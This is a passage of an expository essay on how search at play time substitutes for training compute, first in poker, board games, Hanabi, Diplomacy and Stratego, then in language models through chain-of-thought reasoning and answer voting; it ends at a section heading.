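where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better networks and longer searches both bring the strategy closer to equilibrium, but the solver needs four times as many passes to halve the second term. The theorem assumes that the search considers every legal bet, so it doesn't cover the program that played, which considered only a few.

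DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 486 mbb per hand after a correction for luck. Eleven of the professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. It also won at least 350 mbb per hand in every setting of an automated test that had found large weaknesses in older programs. DeepStack could still have weaknesses, since the test looks for only a limited kind of reply.

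Brown, Sandholm and Amos were less impressed, pointing out that the professionals did not specialize in the two-player game and that DeepStack had never beaten a leading program. Zarick and colleagues, a team that included Brown, later rebuilt DeepStack. Their version lost to Slumbot, a strong program that does no search, by 63 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. The standard error was 40, so the loss could easily be chance.

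The team then kept the network's design but trained it on five times as many three-card situations and twice as many four-card ones. They also added a network for the last round, wrote a faster solver and allowed more bet sizes. The improved program, Supremus, beat Slumbot by 176 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 44. DeepStack's weakness against other programs is therefore little evidence against belief-based values themselves.

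### What the two methods cost

Brown, Sandholm and Amos compare the two approaches using Modicum and DeepStack:

| | Several values per position | Belief-based values |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the value network takes in | 34 | More than 2,000 |
| Numbers it puts out | 4 | More than 1,000 |
| Core hours spent before play | Under 1,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Evaluations of each stopping point in one search | 1 | About 500 |
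| Blueprint close to equilibrium | Needed | Not needed |
| Cost of a more precise search | Grows with the number of continuations | Doesn't grow with precision |

Most of the gap in training comes from what the programs have to learn. Modicum has to learn how a few continuations do against one fixed strategy, while DeepStack's network has to predict the result of equilibrium play for every combination of beliefs. The team's rough estimate is that finding an equilibrium in a large game takes about a thousand times as much computation as finding a best reply.

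The comparison favors Modicum in one respect, because the version that beat both opponents used no value network. It looked up stored values on the first betting round and played out sample hands on the second. When the team replaced the sample hands with the 34-input network, Modicum lost narrowly to one of the two opponents. Modicum also used unsafe solving in the first two betting rounds, so its play had no guarantee.

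Belief-based values have the advantage when no good blueprint exists. A program that uses several values per position needs a strong strategy before it can search, and its builders have to compute that strategy without search. They can do this without shrinking the game. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) reports a program that starts from a neural network trained by self-play. In Goofspiel, a card game of bidding, the program was less exploitable when it searched two or three actions ahead than when it searched one action ahead or used the network alone.

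Continuations also make it easier to exploit a weak opponent. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) let both players choose continuations, so each position has a table of values. If they have a model of how a particular opponent plays, they can use it in place of that opponent's list of continuations. In poker and battleship, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents whose mistakes came after the point where the search stopped. A search can't exploit such mistakes if its value function assumes perfect play from there on.

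### What makes a shortened search sound

Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, show that both methods are cases of one theory, in which the value at the stopping point depends on how the players got there. They also prove that a value function must, in general, take into account every situation consistent with what is publicly known, but nothing beyond that. In experiments on three games, they obtained strategies with low exploitability only when the value network was close to optimal.

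Good values still don't guarantee good play if the program searches again at every decision. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game in which the first player secretly picks heads or tails. A public coin flip then sends the second player to one of two rooms, where they also pick heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the picks match and loses one if they don't.

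The second player is safe as long as the chance of heads averages one half across the rooms. Playing heads every time in room one and tails every time in room two is an equilibrium strategy, and so is an even split in both. But suppose the program searches only when it reaches a room, and finds the first strategy in room one and the second in room two. It then shows heads 75% of the time on average, and a first player who always picks heads wins half a point a round.

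Šustr and colleagues found this flaw in Online Outcome Sampling, a search algorithm whose designers had said it was guaranteed to approach equilibrium. Each search found a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001 points, but the strategy the program played, which combined parts of different searches, had an exploitability of 0.17 points even after a million iterations. Re-solving, as used in DeepStack and Libratus, avoids this because the values carried over from one search constrain the next.

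*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes three limits of these sound methods: the program has to consider every situation consistent with the public information, it needs an explicit model of the game, and it can't handle a continuous range of actions. The first limit alone rules the methods out in Fog of War chess, where there are far too many such situations to list.

Zhang and Sandholm used a theoretically unsound shortcut to stop the search early. Their program, Obscuro, plays chess with hidden information. It gives each position at the edge of its search a single value from the ordinary chess engine Stockfish, which assumes both players can see the whole board. Obscuro still beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4. One value per position evidently can be good enough when the game is close to one without hidden information and the program searches well. For games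 without such a close counterpart, Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the values or letting players choose among continuations, as Brown, Sandholm and Amos did in poker.

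## How much training did search replace in poker?

When Claudico lost to four professionals in 2015, it used almost none of the time it was given. In a lecture at Stanford, Brown recalls that his group sometimes trained its programs for two months on thousands of processors, but that the programs acted almost instantly during a match because they only looked up their moves. The professionals thought about hard decisions, sometimes for five seconds and sometimes for five minutes. Brown began to wonder how much a program would gain by doing the same.

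Luck may have contributed to Claudico's loss. Three of the four professionals finished ahead of it, and their overall margin of 91 mbb per hand was significant at the 90% level but not at the stricter level researchers usually require.

### Why the annual competition favored lookup tables

Some programs had already searched on the last betting round, but the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research groups tested their programs, gave them little time to search. Luck has a large effect on any one hand, so organizers need very many hands to tell two programs apart. According to AAAI, the artificial intelligence association that hosted the 2007 competition, 28 teams planned to enter, and the University of Alberta provided 34 months of computer time so that each program could play millions of hands. At 20 seconds per hand, 34 months would have covered only about 4.5 million hands for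 the whole event.

Teams still had little computing power during play a decade later. In *ACPC 2017*, the organizers' call for entries, Waugh (2016) warned that the machines rented for the matches were weaker than many desktop computers. The maximum submission size also rose to 250 gigabytes. Teams could therefore do little more computing during play, but they could compute more beforehand and store a bigger table.

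Brown and Sandholm's *Baby Tartanian8* (2016) describes the program that won that year's competition. They trained it on 3,408 processor cores for about 600 hours, or 2 million core hours, which produced a 16-terabyte strategy. The competition's limit was 200 gigabytes, so they kept only one action for each situation after the first betting round and stored it in a few bits. In a news release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, *Carnegie Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* (2016), Sandholm says the competition's processing limit also ruled out sophisticated computing during play.

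In the Stanford lecture, Brown gives other reasons why poker researchers neglected search. The field grew out of game theory and reinforcement learning, so few of them had worked on chess or Go. Search also made every experiment require more computation. He thinks the biggest reason is that nobody expected search to help so much. A researcher might reasonably have guessed at a tenfold gain.

### Libratus

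Libratus searched on the last two betting rounds. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, who shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to their results. It won 147 mbb per hand and beat each of them. Brown and Sandholm calculated that a program with no real advantage would do this well about once in 5,000 matches.

Libratus differed from Claudico in its search and also in improving its blueprint overnight. The program used the professionals' bets to find gaps in the blueprint. From the sizes they had used most in the first betting round, it selected some that were far from those already in the blueprint and computed replies to them by morning.

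Test matches against Baby Tartanian8 give a better idea of what search contributed. With its blueprint alone, Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand (95% confidence interval). When the team removed actions that the blueprint rarely chose, which often helps against an opponent that doesn't adapt, Libratus won by 18 ± 21. With search, it won by 63 ± 28. It still won by 59 ± 28 when the team restricted it to bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew, so most of its advantage didn't come from making the opponent round unfamiliar bets.

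Libratus's blueprint took about 6 million core hours, three times as many as Baby Tartanian8's, but without search it was not detectably better in matches. Search added between 45 and 71 mbb per hand, depending on which version of the blueprint is the baseline. The comparison slightly understates how much 6 million core hours of training could improve play, because the team made the blueprint coarse in the last two rounds, where search would replace it.

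The search also used a lot of compute. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that it took about 3 million core hours, or 25 core hours per hand if all of it went into the match. The program used 50 machines for each game, with 1,400 cores in total. The nightly improvements took another 3 million core hours, and experiments and evaluation took 13 million, bringing the total to about 25 million. Carnegie Mellon University says developing the strategies took 15 million core hours, which doesn't clearly match any part of this breakdown.

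### Modicum

After Libratus, Brown and colleagues built Modicum to see how strong a program could be on typical laptop hardware. They computed its blueprint in 700 core hours, using 16 gigabytes of memory. It then played on four cores and averaged 20 seconds per hand. To keep to that average, it saved its solutions for the first betting round and reused them. A search on the second round took 10 to 30 seconds, but many hands end before that round.

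The team tested Modicum against two programs that only looked up their moves. Training Baby Tartanian8 took about 2 million core hours, roughly 2,900 times as many as Modicum, and 18 terabytes of memory. Training Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition, took about 250,000 core hours, roughly 360 times as many as Modicum, and 2 terabytes of memory. The table gives Modicum's winnings in mbb per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

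| How Modicum played | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Naive search, with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Full search, with several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Search improved Modicum's results by 63 mbb per hand against Baby Tartanian8 and by 22 against Slumbot. Naive search alone accounted for 47 of the 63 mbb. The two kinds of search differ only in the values they use where the search stops. From the third betting round on, Modicum always solved to the end of the hand.

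These matches are the best evidence of how much training search replaced in full no-limit hold'em. With 20 seconds of search on four cores, Modicum did slightly better than a program with 2,900 times its training compute. The margin of 6 ± 5 is small, and a match between two programs is weak evidence of how either would do against an opponent who looked for its weaknesses. But the team deliberately avoided bet sizes that the opponents would have to round, which, if anything, put Modicum at a disadvantage. The factor might be even larger, since Libratus's raw blueprint took about 8,600 times as much training compute as Modicum and did no better against Baby Tartanian8 than Modicum did with search. However, Libratus's builders never meant the blueprint to play the last two rounds alone.

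Brown and his colleagues thought that Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus. It had used less than 0.1% of the computing resources.

### Pluribus

Pluribus extended depth-limited search to six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that it was stronger than top professionals. Its blueprint strategy cost $144 to compute and needed less than 512 gigabytes of memory.

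During play, Pluribus ran on one machine with two processors, 28 cores and less than 128 gigabytes of memory. *Let's Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, puts the retail price of two such processors and that much memory at $1,750. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Pluribus searched much as Modicum did on the second betting round, except that every simulated player, not only the opponent, chose among the four continuations.

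Thirteen professionals, each with more than a million dollars in career winnings, played against Pluribus online between June 1 and June 12, 2019, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's article *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*. TechSpot reports that Pluribus won an average of $5 a hand, or about 50 mbb with a $100 big blind. This can't be compared directly with Libratus's 147 mbb, because the number of players changes how much a strong player can expect to win.

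Brown says in the Stanford lecture that Pluribus would have been possible 20 years earlier if people had known how to build it. That is more plausible for the algorithms than for the hardware, since training needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Facebook AI, which worked with Carnegie Mellon on Pluribus, attributes the low training cost to faster self-play algorithms as well as search. Pluribus is also weaker evidence than Modicum of how much training search can save, because its published win was over humans, not over a program with a known amount of training.

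### Was 20 seconds of search worth a factor of 100,000?

Brown's best-known figure is much larger than Modicum's 2,900. According to VentureBeat, he said at a conference in October 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He at first thought the result was a bug. In three years of work he had scaled his programs up by a factor of 100, and he now expected that work to seem minor by comparison.

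In the Stanford lecture, Brown derives the factor of 100,000 from a chart of exploitability against the number of groups into which a program sorts its hands. Using a hundred times as many groups cut exploitability to about half, while adding search cut it to about a seventh. He gets the factor by extending the line for programs without search until it reaches the level of programs with search.

In his slides, Brown attributes this chart to the 2017 paper in which he and Sandholm introduced reach solving, and describes the game as medium-sized. The game in the paper that best fits this description is turn hold'em, which ends after the fourth public card. Its last betting round has 55,190,538 card situations for each sequence of bets. The table shows exploitability in mbb per hand, without search and with the paper's best search method.

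| Groups of hands | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

The paper doesn't state a factor of 100,000, but a reader can calculate a similar one from these numbers. Without search, going from 200 groups to 20,000 divides exploitability by 684.6 / 345.5 = 1.98, which agrees with Brown's "about half". With 200 groups, search divides it by 684.6 / 113.3 = 6.04, slightly less than his sevenfold. If every hundredfold increase in groups divides exploitability by 1.98, matching the search takes ln 6.04 / ln 1.98 = 2.63 such increases, or about 180,000 times as many groups (100^2.63).

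Brown's arithmetic is therefore correct, but it extrapolates far beyond the data. The line matches search at about 36 million groups, 1,800 times the largest number tested. That is also close to the 55 million situations in the full game. At 55 million groups, the line predicts an exploitability of about 107 mbb per hand, which can't be right, because every situation would have its own group and exploitability would be close to zero.

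The line could be wrong in either direction before that point. If exploitability starts to drop faster as the groups become small, a blueprint would catch up with search sooner, and the factor would be smaller. But the gains were shrinking in the data, where the first tenfold increase in groups lowered exploitability by 32% and the second by 26%. If each further tenfold increase lowered it by 26%, a blueprint would need about 113 million groups to match search, twice the number of situations in the game. The turn hold'em results show only that the factor is more than 100, because a blueprint with 20,000 groups and no search was three times as exploitable as one with 200 groups and search. The size of the game limits the factor to at most 276,000.

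The ceiling also depends on the blueprint. No abstraction can be finer than the game itself, so for a program that starts with 20,000 groups the ceiling is a factor of about 2,760. A factor of 100,000 is possible in this game only because the starting abstraction was so coarse.

Brown and Sandholm also tested two smaller versions of hold'em, for which the comparison needs no extrapolation. Both end after the first three public cards and have about 1.3 million card situations per betting sequence. In the version with fewer bet sizes, exploitability was 9.6 mbb per hand for 200 groups with search and 9.1 for 30,000 groups without it, so search replaced slightly less than a 150-fold increase in the number of groups. In the version with more bet sizes, the figures were 49.1 and 41.4, and interpolating between the measured points gives a factor of about 110.

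The gap between these games and turn hold'em is probably due to their size. With 30,000 groups, each group in the smaller games covers only about 43 situations. With 20,000 groups in turn hold'em, each covers about 2,760, so a table of practical size misses far more detail and search has more to add. Full no-limit hold'em has 2.4 billion card combinations on its last round, which suggests a large factor there too, though nobody can measure exploitability in that game.

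The factor depends even more on how the program searches. In turn hold'em, strictly safe re-solving with 200 groups reached 454.9 mbb per hand, barely better than 2,000 groups without search, so this search was worth a factor of about 12. The best method, which used estimated payoffs, reached 113.3, and unsafe solving reached 130.4.

Brown's wording at the conference also combines two things that the chart doesn't measure. The number of groups is the size of the stored strategy, comparable to the number of parameters in a neural network. A larger table would need more training, probably at least in proportion, but the chart doesn't record training time. The compute used in 20 seconds of search depends on the number of cores. It is 80 core-seconds on Modicum's four cores and nearly 8 core-hours, or 350 times as much, on the 1,400 cores of Libratus.

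Modicum's factor of 2,900 is the safer figure for training compute in the full game because it is based on matches that were actually played. It is still far larger than the tenfold gain that poker researchers might have expected.

### When the saving runs out

A program that searches saves compute once but pays for the search in every hand. If T is the compute spent before play, c the compute spent per hand and N the number of hands, then

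total compute = T + c × N

Suppose two programs are equally strong, and the first relies on a lookup table while the second searches. They have used the same total after

N = (T₁ − T₂) / (c₂ − c₁)

hands. Modicum uses 4 cores for 20 seconds, so its c is 80 / 3,600, or about 0.022 core hours. Looking up a move costs almost nothing. Against Baby Tartanian8, the break-even point is (2,000,000 − 700) / 0.022, or about 90 million hands. Against Slumbot it is about 11 million.

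Ninety million hands is more than one person could play, since even the hypothetical lifetime player in the solution of limit hold'em plays only 61 million. In a match as long as Libratus's, Modicum would use about 3,400 core hours in all, less than 0.2% of what Baby Tartanian8 used in training. But an online service that dealt a million hands a day would use up the saving in three months, and after that the lookup table would use less computation in total.

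The competition's rules seem less shortsighted given how much computing the organizers would have had to provide. Ten million hands of Modicum's play would take about 220,000 core hours, nearly as much as Slumbot's entire training.

The same formula shows how soon play uses more compute than training did. The figures per hand come from the number of cores and the average time per hand or, for Libratus, from the total compute used for search.

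| Program | Core hours before play | Core hours per hand | Hands until play has cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 | 2,000,000 | Almost none | Out of reach |
| Slumbot | 250,000 | Almost none | Out of reach |
| Libratus | 9,000,000, with nightly improvements | 25 | 360,000 |
| Modicum | 700 | 0.022 | 31,500 |
| Pluribus | 12,400 | 0.16 | 80,000 |

The later programs cost little to train and run. Pluribus's 12,400 core hours cost $144, or about 1.2 cents per core hour. At that price, Pluribus's search costs about a fifth of a cent per hand, and Modicum's whole blueprint costs $8, compared with $23,000 for Baby Tartanian8's. A player with real money at stake would pay for the search, but a website offering free practice games to millions of people might prefer the precomputed table.

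The break-even points are approximate because core hours leave out memory, and processors from different years do different amounts of work in an hour. They also rest on the assumption that a lookup table of equal strength exists. No program had beaten top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em before Libratus, so there was no equally strong program without search whose training compute could be compared with the compute Libratus used for search.

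## Does the same exchange appear in other games?

The poker matches compare only a few finished programs, so they don't show how the tradeoff changes as compute gradually moves from training to play. Measuring that requires testing many versions of one program, each with many amounts of search. Jones (2021) did this for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Both players see the whole board, and a researcher can make the game harder by enlarging it.

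### Hex

Jones used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search uses both to look ahead, running the network about once for each position, or node, that it adds to the tree. The network plays better with search than without, so it can learn from the games it plays with search.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. The snapshots played about 700 million games against one another. He turned the results into Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and set perfect play at zero.

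Playing strength rose smoothly with training compute, by about 500 points for each tenfold increase between beginner level and perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a much simpler contest, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. He says the similarity may be a coincidence.

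All these programs searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search on the 9 × 9 Hex board from 1 node, which amounts to no search, to 512. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. At that rate, going from 1 node to 512 replaces about a 200-fold increase in training. That is much less than Modicum's 2,900-fold in poker, but Modicum was compared with programs that looked up their moves in a coarse table, while Jones's networks had learned from games played with search.

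Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute at play time than in training, and he was surprised that the two kinds of compute traded so evenly. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

On his fitted curve, near-perfect play on the 9 × 9 board takes about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP of training. He also reports that a network needing 500,000 FLOP per run is big enough for perfect play there, so a 64-node search takes about 32 million FLOP, or one part in 500 million of the training compute. With a tenth of the training, the network would have to search 960 nodes per move to play equally well, which is somewhat beyond the range he tested. The extra search would use up the saving after about 33 million moves, or at least 800,000 games.

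### Connect Four, checkers and Go

The slope Jones found doesn't hold for every board game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters. Strength again rose smoothly with training compute, but a tenfold increase added only about 220 points, less than half as much as in Hex. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games or from the shape of the networks.

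They did not vary the search at play time, so they did not measure an exchange rate. But if search helped as much in these games as it does in Hex, about three times as much search, instead of 15 times as much, would make up for a tenfold cut in training.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse at checkers and Oware, a board game of capturing seeds. In both games, play converges on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The larger networks got better at those positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more. Every program searched 300 steps per move, so it is unclear whether more search would have made up for the loss.

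The best-known comparison of a program with and without search comes from Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move, and at 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most probable, without search. The lower rating is slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, and far below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

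The gap of 2,130 points shows that search made the Go program much stronger, but not how much training it replaced. Brown converted the benefit of search in poker into training compute, but the rates available here come from Hex and Connect Four, not Go. At the Hex rate of 500 points per tenfold increase in training, the network would need about 18,000 times as much training to match the searching program. At the Connect Four rate, it would need nearly five billion times as much.

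### Hanabi and Diplomacy

Players in Hex and Go see the whole board and have directly opposed interests. Hanabi is instead a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The team scores up to 25 points.

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a blueprint that all the players know. When the searching player has to act, it lists the cards it might hold, simulates the rest of the game many times for each possible action, and picks the action with the best average result. The simulations assume that everyone follows the blueprint from then on. Lerer and colleagues prove that this search can't do worse than the blueprint, apart from an error that shrinks with more simulations.

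The guarantee fails if two players search independently, because each interprets the other's hints as if they came from the blueprint rather than from a search. The players can avoid this by repeating each other's searches for every hand the searcher might have held, but early in a two-player game there can be nearly 10 million such hands. The program therefore waits until later hints have narrowed the possibilities, and follows the blueprint in the meantime. With a limit of 10,000 hands, the players could search on 86% of turns.

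The two-player program scored 24.61 on average, against a previous best of 24.08. Part of that gain may come from the new blueprint, so a later program gives a better test of search. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) played 10,000 games under each condition with the same network. The table shows the share of games with a perfect score.

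| Players | Nobody searches | One player searches | Everyone searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| 4 | 69% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 27% | 39% | 58% |

Search helped most in the five-player game, where the network alone was weakest.

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time, and it's hard to win without help from rivals. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied the version in which players can't talk. They trained a blueprint to imitate people on 46,148 online games. On each turn, their program SearchBot takes a few dozen likely sets of orders for each player and computes an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone follows the blueprint afterward. There is no proof that this produces good play with seven players.

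Search still worked very well. A player of average strength scores 14.3%, or one seventh. Against six copies of DipNet, an earlier program, the blueprint scored 20.2% alone and 51.1% with search. Two leading human players also each played against six copies of a program, for a total of 35 games per program. They scored 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. Adding search lowered the experts' score by about as many points as better training had. But SearchBot took 2 to 20 minutes per turn on a graphics processor, whereas the blueprint needs only one pass through its network.

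### Stratego

Stratego is a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, with more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned it by self-play and used no search. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 counted games on a website, though Sokota and colleagues say its opponents there were well below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

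Sokota's team built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses search. They estimate that training it cost less than $8,000, while training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

The team credits the saving of millions of dollars mainly to a better training method and a fast simulator, not to search. The learning rule makes large changes to the strategy early in training and small ones later, which keeps self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

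The team also rated Ataraxos with several kinds of search. Before each move, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program then plays out its possible moves against those predictions and shifts its strategy toward the moves that did best. The times are for one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip.

| How Ataraxos chose its moves | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.004 | 2095 |
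| 200 simulations, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 simulations, 40 moves deep (used against Niemeijer) | 1.26 | 2218 |
| The same, with guesses that assume random play | 1.07 | 2148 |
| The same, with no penalty for departing from the network | 1.26 | 1733 |

The full search used about 300 times as much compute as the network alone and gained 123 points, enough to win about two games in three against it. The gain is useful but tiny compared with the gain in Go. Sokota and colleagues explain that it is limited because the search only imitates one extra step of training.

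In the last row, search without the penalty made the program much weaker than it was with no search. The simulations use the network to play both sides, so they measure how well a move does against a copy of the program. As a result, the search chose moves that exploited the network's quirks. Unsafe solving in poker has a similar flaw, because it treats an assumption about the opponent as a fact.

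In Barrage Stratego, a variant in which each player has eight pieces, the network won 50-game matches without search against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Niemeijer, who ranked first, lost by 26 games to 21, and then by 31 to 14 when the program used search in a second match. The larger margin fits with the ratings, but a difference of that size over 50 games could be chance.

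Training alone has produced very strong programs for some hidden-information games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors to play the online strategy game Generals.io. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The two improvements they highlight are both to training: averaging the network's parameters over time and learning only from the most informative moves. Lisý and Schmid were already familiar with search, because they had helped build DeepStack, which searches during play. According to Zhang and Sandholm, the strong programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 also relied on learning alone, largely because nobody had a search method that could handle so much hidden information.

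### Fog of War chess

Zhang and Sandholm's Obscuro is at the opposite extreme from DeepNash. It has no blueprint for the whole game, so it relies on search for nearly everything. It runs on consumer hardware. It beat the top-ranked human and won 97 of 100 games against players of varied strength. But its position evaluations come from Stockfish, so it benefits from the work that went into an ordinary chess engine.

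Obscuro can't play without searching, but Zhang and Sandholm varied its time per move from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds, with 10,000 games for each comparison. In each of the first three doublings, the program scored about 56.5% against the version with half the time, a gain of about 45 Elo points. In each of the last three, it scored only about 52.3%, a gain of about 16 points. All eight doublings, a 256-fold increase in time, add up to about 240 points.

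### When search pays

Search depends on good judgments about where a line of play leads. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation in Obscuro with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the original program scored 81.9% against the weakened one. But the weakened program still scored 55% against the best earlier program for the game, which used an inferior search. A better search can therefore make up for some, but not all, bad judgment.

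The program's assumptions about the other players also matter. Gray and colleagues tested a Diplomacy program that looked for the best reply to the blueprint rather than for an equilibrium. It scored 69.3% against six copies of the blueprint, compared with 52.7% for SearchBot. But it scored only 11.1%, below average, against six copies of SearchBot.

Hidden information also makes search take more computation in most of these games, because the list of what the other players might hold is longer than in hold'em. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact list with a neural network's estimate. Ataraxos uses the same idea, and the table suggests how much it matters. Search gained 123 points with the network's estimate and 53 with guesses that assumed random play, although the margins of error are wide. Obscuro keeps a full list of possible positions, usually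 no more than a million, but reasons from a random sample of a few hundred.

Finally, the program has to simulate moves quickly. Ataraxos can play 1,000 simulations of 40 moves in little more than a second because its builders wrote a Stratego simulator that runs entirely on graphics processors. Diplomacy is slower because the program has to simulate all seven players, each of whom gives orders to several units at once, with about 26 valid orders for each unit. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for many other decisions with hidden information if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Such a simulator is much easier to build for a board game than for a business negotiation, where nobody can list all the moves or work out exactly how the other side will respond.

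## How does a language model use compute when it answers, and is that search?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and does a predictable amount of arithmetic for each. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, approximate it as

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × tokens so far)

where the width is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token. (The first author is Bradley Brown, not Noam Brown.) Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. By this formula its first token costs about 140 billion operations, and a model of that size would need nearly three times as many per token after 100,000 tokens. To put more compute behind an answer from a given model, somebody has to make it write more tokens. They can go into one long chain of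 thought, many separate answers, scores for half-finished answers, or the steps of a long task.

### One longer chain

A model asked for 17 × 24 with no working has to produce 408 at once. If it writes a chain of thought, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then add them, and each line becomes input for the next. The model writes tokens one at a time, so a chain ten times as long takes at least ten times as long to write.

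On some problems, one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Suppose the way out of a maze passes ten junctions, each with one wrong turn that leads to a short dead end. A chain with room to try both turns at each junction gets out in about 20 steps, but a chain with room for only ten steps has to guess at every junction and gets out on average once in 1,024 attempts.

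Developers can force a chain of reasoning to continue by blocking the marker that ends it and adding the word "Wait", a blunt method described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). But longer reasoning helps only up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 41.4% with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. At the highest limit, extra reasoning turned right answers into wrong ones nearly three times as often as the reverse.

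A model can use its tokens better by running several chains in parallel than by extending one. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), small reasoning models with 16,000 tokens per question were about 22% more accurate when they split the tokens among parallel chains than when they were prompted with "Wait" to continue a single chain.

### Many answers and a vote

Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The simplest way to combine them is to take the most common one. A hundred answers take a hundred times as much compute as one, but a company with enough chips can produce them all at once, so the user waits no longer.

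Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote among a hundred sampled answers is then almost always right. But if a single wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, a vote among enough samples is almost always wrong. Voting finds the model's most common answer, so once there are enough samples to identify it, taking more doesn't change the result.

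The early gains from voting can be large. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote among 40 answers raised Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems, and gains diminish beyond about that number. Brown says in the 2026 slides that consensus raised Google's Minerva from 33.6% to 50.3% on the harder MATH test, and that the gains level off before 100 samples. When Bradley Brown's team tested the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, voting and two methods that used a scoring model each gained less than one percentage point between 100 and 10,000 answers per problem.

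Voting can do harm on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. Voting raised their average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. On those questions the models usually favored a wrong answer, so voting discarded the occasional correct one.

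A vote among different models avoids some of this, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that such a vote can beat a specialized model that scores each step of the reasoning.

### Many answers and a checker

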